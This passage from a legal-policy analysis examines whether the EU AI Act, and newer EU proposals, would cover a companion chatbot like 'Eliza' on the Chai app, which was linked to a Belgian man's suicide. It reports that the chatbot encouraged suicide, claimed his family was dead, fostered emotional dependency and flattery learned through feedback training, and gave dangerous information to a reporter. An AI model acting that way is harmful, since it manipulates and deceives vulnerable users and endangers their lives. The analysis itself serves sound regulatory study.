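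The case could still have influenced the final wording, since the responsible committees voted on the text on 11 May 2023, six weeks after the story broke. The wider ban also addresses, at least in part, the open letter's complaint that the draft offered little protection against emotional manipulation.

Parliament's changes to the high-risk list suggest that the case had limited influence. Members added systems for influencing elections and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, both of which affect what people think or do. Companion chatbots would have fitted beside them, but Parliament did not add them, even though a higher risk level was the most specific change that Michel and De Ketelaere had asked for after the death. The case most likely did no more than strengthen support for a change to the manipulation ban that others had already proposed, and the public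 record contains no direct evidence even of that. The trilogue was held in private, so somebody may have raised the case there without any public record of it.

### Agreement and adoption under the Belgian presidency

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023 after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. This was awkward for Michel, who had promised in June to make the risk levels a priority during Belgium's Council presidency. The three institutions had already settled those levels when the presidency began in January 2024.

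Belgium now had to protect the deal. France and Germany wanted looser rules for general-purpose models because they feared for European companies. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted*, the Belgian presidency had little time before the Parliament's term ended, resisted significant changes and presented the text as "take-it-or-leave-it". The member states' representatives endorsed it unanimously on 2 February. Reopening the text to raise the risk level of chatbots would have encouraged France and Germany to seek their own changes, so a Belgian government that wanted any AI Act at all had good reason not to try.

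Parliament approved the agreed text in March, and the Council adopted it on 21 May 2024 without discussion. Michel's role at that meeting is a little unclear. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 21 May 2024* (2024) quotes both him and Petra De Sutter, Belgium's telecommunications minister, but does not name a chair. Agence Europe reported that the two had co-chaired an informal meeting of the EU's digital ministers in April. A Belga report carried by European Newsroom credits Michel with steering the Act's approval on behalf of the presidency.

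Michel did not mention the case in the statements that the Council and Belga published that day, though fourteen months earlier he had called Pierre's death a serious precedent. He spoke of balancing encouragement for a fast-changing technology with respect for citizens' fundamental rights. His silence is weak evidence about whether the case had influenced him, because a politician celebrating a new law has little reason to recall a demand that the law does not meet.

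Austria made the remark closest to that demand in a statement it attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024). It objected that the Commission's power to add uses to the high-risk list was still too narrow from a consumer policy perspective. Austria pointed out that even if the Commission decided that "virtual assistants" belonged on the list, it could not add them, because they fell outside the eight areas that the Act lays down. Austria did not refer to the Belgian case, but it had identified the same obstacle that Michel had faced in March 2023, and the Act became law without removing it.

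## Whether the finished Act covers a chatbot like Eliza

The AI Act did not apply when Pierre died, so no authority could have used it against Chai over his conversations with Eliza. If a company offered the same app in the EU in December 2026, with the same model and default persona and no warning about suicide, the transparency duty would certainly apply. The manipulation ban might well apply too, and more easily than its wording suggests. The high-risk requirements and the rules for general-purpose AI models almost certainly would not apply.

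### The manipulation ban

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published the same month, explain how authorities should interpret it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The ban on manipulative techniques has four conditions: a company puts a system on the market or uses it, the system deploys a banned technique, the technique is meant to distort behaviour or has that effect, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Chai clearly meets the first, because it offered the app to Europeans under its own name.

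The technique is harder to establish. Eliza's messages were ordinary visible text, so "subliminal" still doesn't describe them well. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025), a researcher at the University of Antwerp, tests the Belgian case against the ban. He suggests the term might still apply because talk of heaven may have worked as conceptual priming, in which exposure to one idea makes related thoughts or actions more likely. He concedes that this would be very hard to prove in court.

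"Purposefully manipulative" is a more promising basis for covering Eliza, even though "purposefully" suggests intent and Chai wanted people to enjoy the app and had nothing to gain from a user's death. The European Commission reads the phrase as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, and accepts that a system can use such techniques without anyone intending it to. One of its examples is a system that learns to manipulate through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Chai used. If the people who judge the replies prefer flattery and agreement, training makes both more common, even if the company didn't intend that.

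Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, but only if the provider has taken appropriate measures against reasonably likely significant harm. Chai does not seem to have done so while Pierre was using the app, since the app later encouraged De Standaard's reporter to commit suicide and showed no warning. The crisis message Chai added afterwards would have given it a better argument, though not a very good one, because Vice still obtained dangerous information on request.

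An authority could also call Eliza deceptive because one reply stated that Pierre's wife and children were dead. The Commission tends to excuse accidental falsehoods only where the provider has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. But the reply is weaker evidence than Eliza's weeks of agreement and declared affection, because Pierre could see that his family was alive and nothing in the published accounts shows that he believed the reply.

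For the condition on distorted behaviour, the European Commission borrows a test from consumer law, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect people's decisions. The condition itself seems to require proof of what Pierre would have decided without the chatbot, which nobody has. The Commission normally considers the average member of the affected group, but it can consider a particular individual where manipulation is personalised. In its example of a well-being chatbot that leads users into dangerous exercise, the ban applies if the chatbot can distort some users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider has not taken proper precautions.

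On this reading, an authority could rely on tests of the app and records of its training, without reconstructing Pierre's last weeks. A company would surely object that the Act's wording is "thereby causing" a decision, not being likely to cause one. It could add that the Commission wants the bans read narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The lighter test is still defensible because the Act lets authorities step in when harm is only reasonably likely, which would make little sense if they first had to wait for someone to make a distorted decision.

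The harm condition is the easiest of the remaining three. The European Commission lists a chatbot that encourages suicide among its examples of harm. It also describes a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, with suicidal behaviour as a possible result. This is very close to what La Libre reported about Eliza, although the Commission cites academic research on companion apps there, not the Belgian case. The Commission does not treat companionship itself as manipulation. An app that uses human-like traits to appeal to users but is unlikely to cause unhealthy dependency or other serious harm falls outside the ban.

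Chai could still argue that the harm came from elsewhere. Providers are not responsible for outside factors that they could not reasonably foresee, such as a user becoming depressed because of events in his private life. Pierre's anxiety began long before he used Eliza, but he typed his fears into the app and the replies built on them, so his anxiety was hardly an outside factor. Krook adds that such harm is arguably foreseeable now that the case is public. This is a good argument against any company that offers the same app today, but it does not show what Chai should have foreseen in early 2023.

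Krook doubts that the ban would cover Eliza. He calls the bar "exceptionally high", mainly because of the word "purposefully" and because the man was already ill. The Commission's reading resolves much of his objection about intent, which relies on a recital from Parliament's 2023 draft. His doubts about causation are stronger, though mainly if an authority tries to prove what caused this one death.

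The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is less useful here. It does not require an authority to show that the system impaired an informed decision, but the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the European Commission, loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it. Disability includes long-term mental impairments that hinder someone's participation in society. Pierre's anxiety might qualify, since it had lasted about two years and cut him off from other people, but a psychiatrist had seen no reason to prescribe treatment.

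### The transparency duty

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, when national authorities also gained their enforcement powers, according to a European Commission press release (2026). The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are also non-binding, give the details. The European Commission (2026) approved them in draft on 20 July and postponed formal adoption until translations were ready.

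Chai would have the duty as a provider. A company that modifies someone else's generative AI system, for example with new training data, and offers the result under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. EleutherAI would have no duties under Article 50, because it released an open model for others to build on rather than a finished chatbot.

Chai probably could not claim that its slogan, "Chat with AI friends", made a notice unnecessary. The European Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to those where there is "almost no doubt" about what the user is dealing with, and excludes apps open to a general public that includes vulnerable people. It also thinks one notice is probably not enough for AI companions, or where users may express distress, and expects periodic reminders.

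Those reminders would have told Pierre something he already knew. The Commission hopes disclosure will help people judge how far to trust a system, but Krook argues it may have the opposite effect. He compares chatbots to a magic show, where the audience knows the magician is deceiving them but falls for the trick anyway. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the original ELIZA program in the 1960s, was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with a machine. In later research that Krook cites, Xie and Pentina found that Replika users became attached to the app when they felt it gave them support and psychological security. Brandtzaeg and colleagues found users who described Replika as artificial but still considered it a friend.

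These studies have a limitation that Krook does not discuss. They cover Replika users, and people put off by the idea of an AI friend would not have become users, so the studies cannot show how many people disclosure protects. Pierre, however, knew that Eliza was an AI and was not put off.

There is less support for Krook's further claim that disclosure can deepen trust. His best evidence is a Meta-funded experiment by Andrade and colleagues, which tested notices modelled on the Act's transparency duty and found that people trusted an application more when they knew it used AI. But he also cites contrary results. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while less specialised doctors did not. None of these studies measured attachment to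 a companion over several weeks. Krook's claim does fit Pierre, who placed his hopes in AI before he opened the app, but there is not enough evidence to extend it to users in general.

### The high-risk list

Companion chatbots fall outside the eight areas of the high-risk list, so the Commission cannot add them. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, argued in late 2024 that planned Australian rules should treat companion chatbots as high-risk. He was writing after the death of a 14-year-old American who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a competitor of Chai, and he also cited the Belgian case.

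Fraser argues that these products produce unpredictable and sometimes manipulative content, that many of their users are young, and that some companies have marketed them to people who are lonely or mentally ill. A label does little to address these problems. He wants providers to manage risks, test their systems and monitor them in use, and wants these duties to cover the underlying general-purpose models too. He also describes an alternative to a fixed list, in which a system's status would depend on the severity and extent of its risks, including those to mental health. That would avoid the EU's problem with the eight areas, but companies would find it harder to know in advance which rules applied to them.

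One objection is that companion chatbots are hard to define. Because classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, a company could call its companion a general assistant and change little else. A definition broad enough to prevent this would also cover ordinary assistants that some people confide in. Human oversight is also awkward, because supervising private conversations effectively could mean having employees read very intimate messages.

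These objections count against copying the whole high-risk regime, but not against Fraser's demand for testing. Legally required tests before release would probably have revealed the fault that De Standaard's reporter found. The manipulation ban, by contrast, depends on an authority noticing the product after people have started using it.

Fraser also wants regulators to have an "off switch" for dangerous systems. The 2021 draft gave authorities that power over any dangerous AI system, but Article 82 of the final Act limits it to high-risk systems. If a companion chatbot displayed the required notices and fell outside the manipulation ban, an authority that still considered it dangerous would have to use other laws.

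Even high-risk status would not yet have imposed these duties on Chai. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It also banned "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

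The amendment does not seem to cover companion chatbots, since commentators still described a later proposal as Europe's first rules for them. Companion chatbots are not closely comparable to nudification apps, because a nudification app harms the person in the picture when it works as intended, while many people use a companion chatbot without coming to harm.

### The rules for general-purpose models

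The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they depend partly on how much computation went into training. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. EleutherAI trained GPT-J, which has about 6.05 billion parameters, on about 402 billion tokens:

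6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 operations

In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission says that training with 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, is an indication that a model is general-purpose. GPT-J was trained with about a seventh of that number, and roughly one seven-hundredth of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

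The lower threshold is only indicative, so an authority could perhaps still argue that GPT-J is general-purpose because people can adapt it to many tasks. Even then, EleutherAI would be exempt from most of the documentation duties because it released the model openly. The remaining duties, on copyright and training data, would not have made Eliza safer.

Chai's fine-tuning would probably not have made it a model provider either. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For GPT-J, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^21 operations, equivalent to further training on about 134 billion tokens. Tuning a model for conversation normally uses a tiny fraction of that.

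A company building Eliza today would probably choose a newer model. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, which is well above the lower threshold. Passing the threshold would change very little for users, because it would give Meta duties about documentation and copyright but would not require the app's maker to test how the chatbot treats someone in distress.

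### Proposals for the gaps

In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents consent. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would regulate companion chatbots directly. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

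Article 14 of the proposal covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to assess risks before release and avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, their systems could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh sees this as a move from regulating what a chatbot says to regulating the relationship it creates, since messages that look harmless one by one can build dependency over weeks. This describes Pierre's conversations better than anything in the AI Act does, but Article 14 is concerned with minors and Pierre was in his thirties.

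Adults might benefit indirectly, because an app open to everyone is also open to minors. A company could redesign the app for all its users, or check ages and keep the old design for adults. A company that wants users to love its chatbots, as Chai did, would have good reason to choose age checks.

Roeingh points out other weaknesses. The memory limit could make a chatbot forget that a child mentioned suicide the night before, which is why the proposal needs its safety exception. Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although Chai gave Eliza its emotional manner through training. Small companies would not have to monitor their systems after release, and Chai had only a handful of employees in 2023.

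The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults as well. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover in cases that the Commission handles itself. The proposal's test of vulnerability includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which could cover Pierre's despair whether or not it counted as a disability.

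But consumer law mostly concerns what people buy, so the new ban would more naturally cover Chai's persistent subscription offers than a conversation about death. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope and coherence. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal, which would apply only a year after entering into force.

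The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims for death and medically recognised psychological harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely. The directive comes too late for Pierre's family, but it could help a family in the same position more than the AI Act, which provides for fines on companies but not compensation for relatives.
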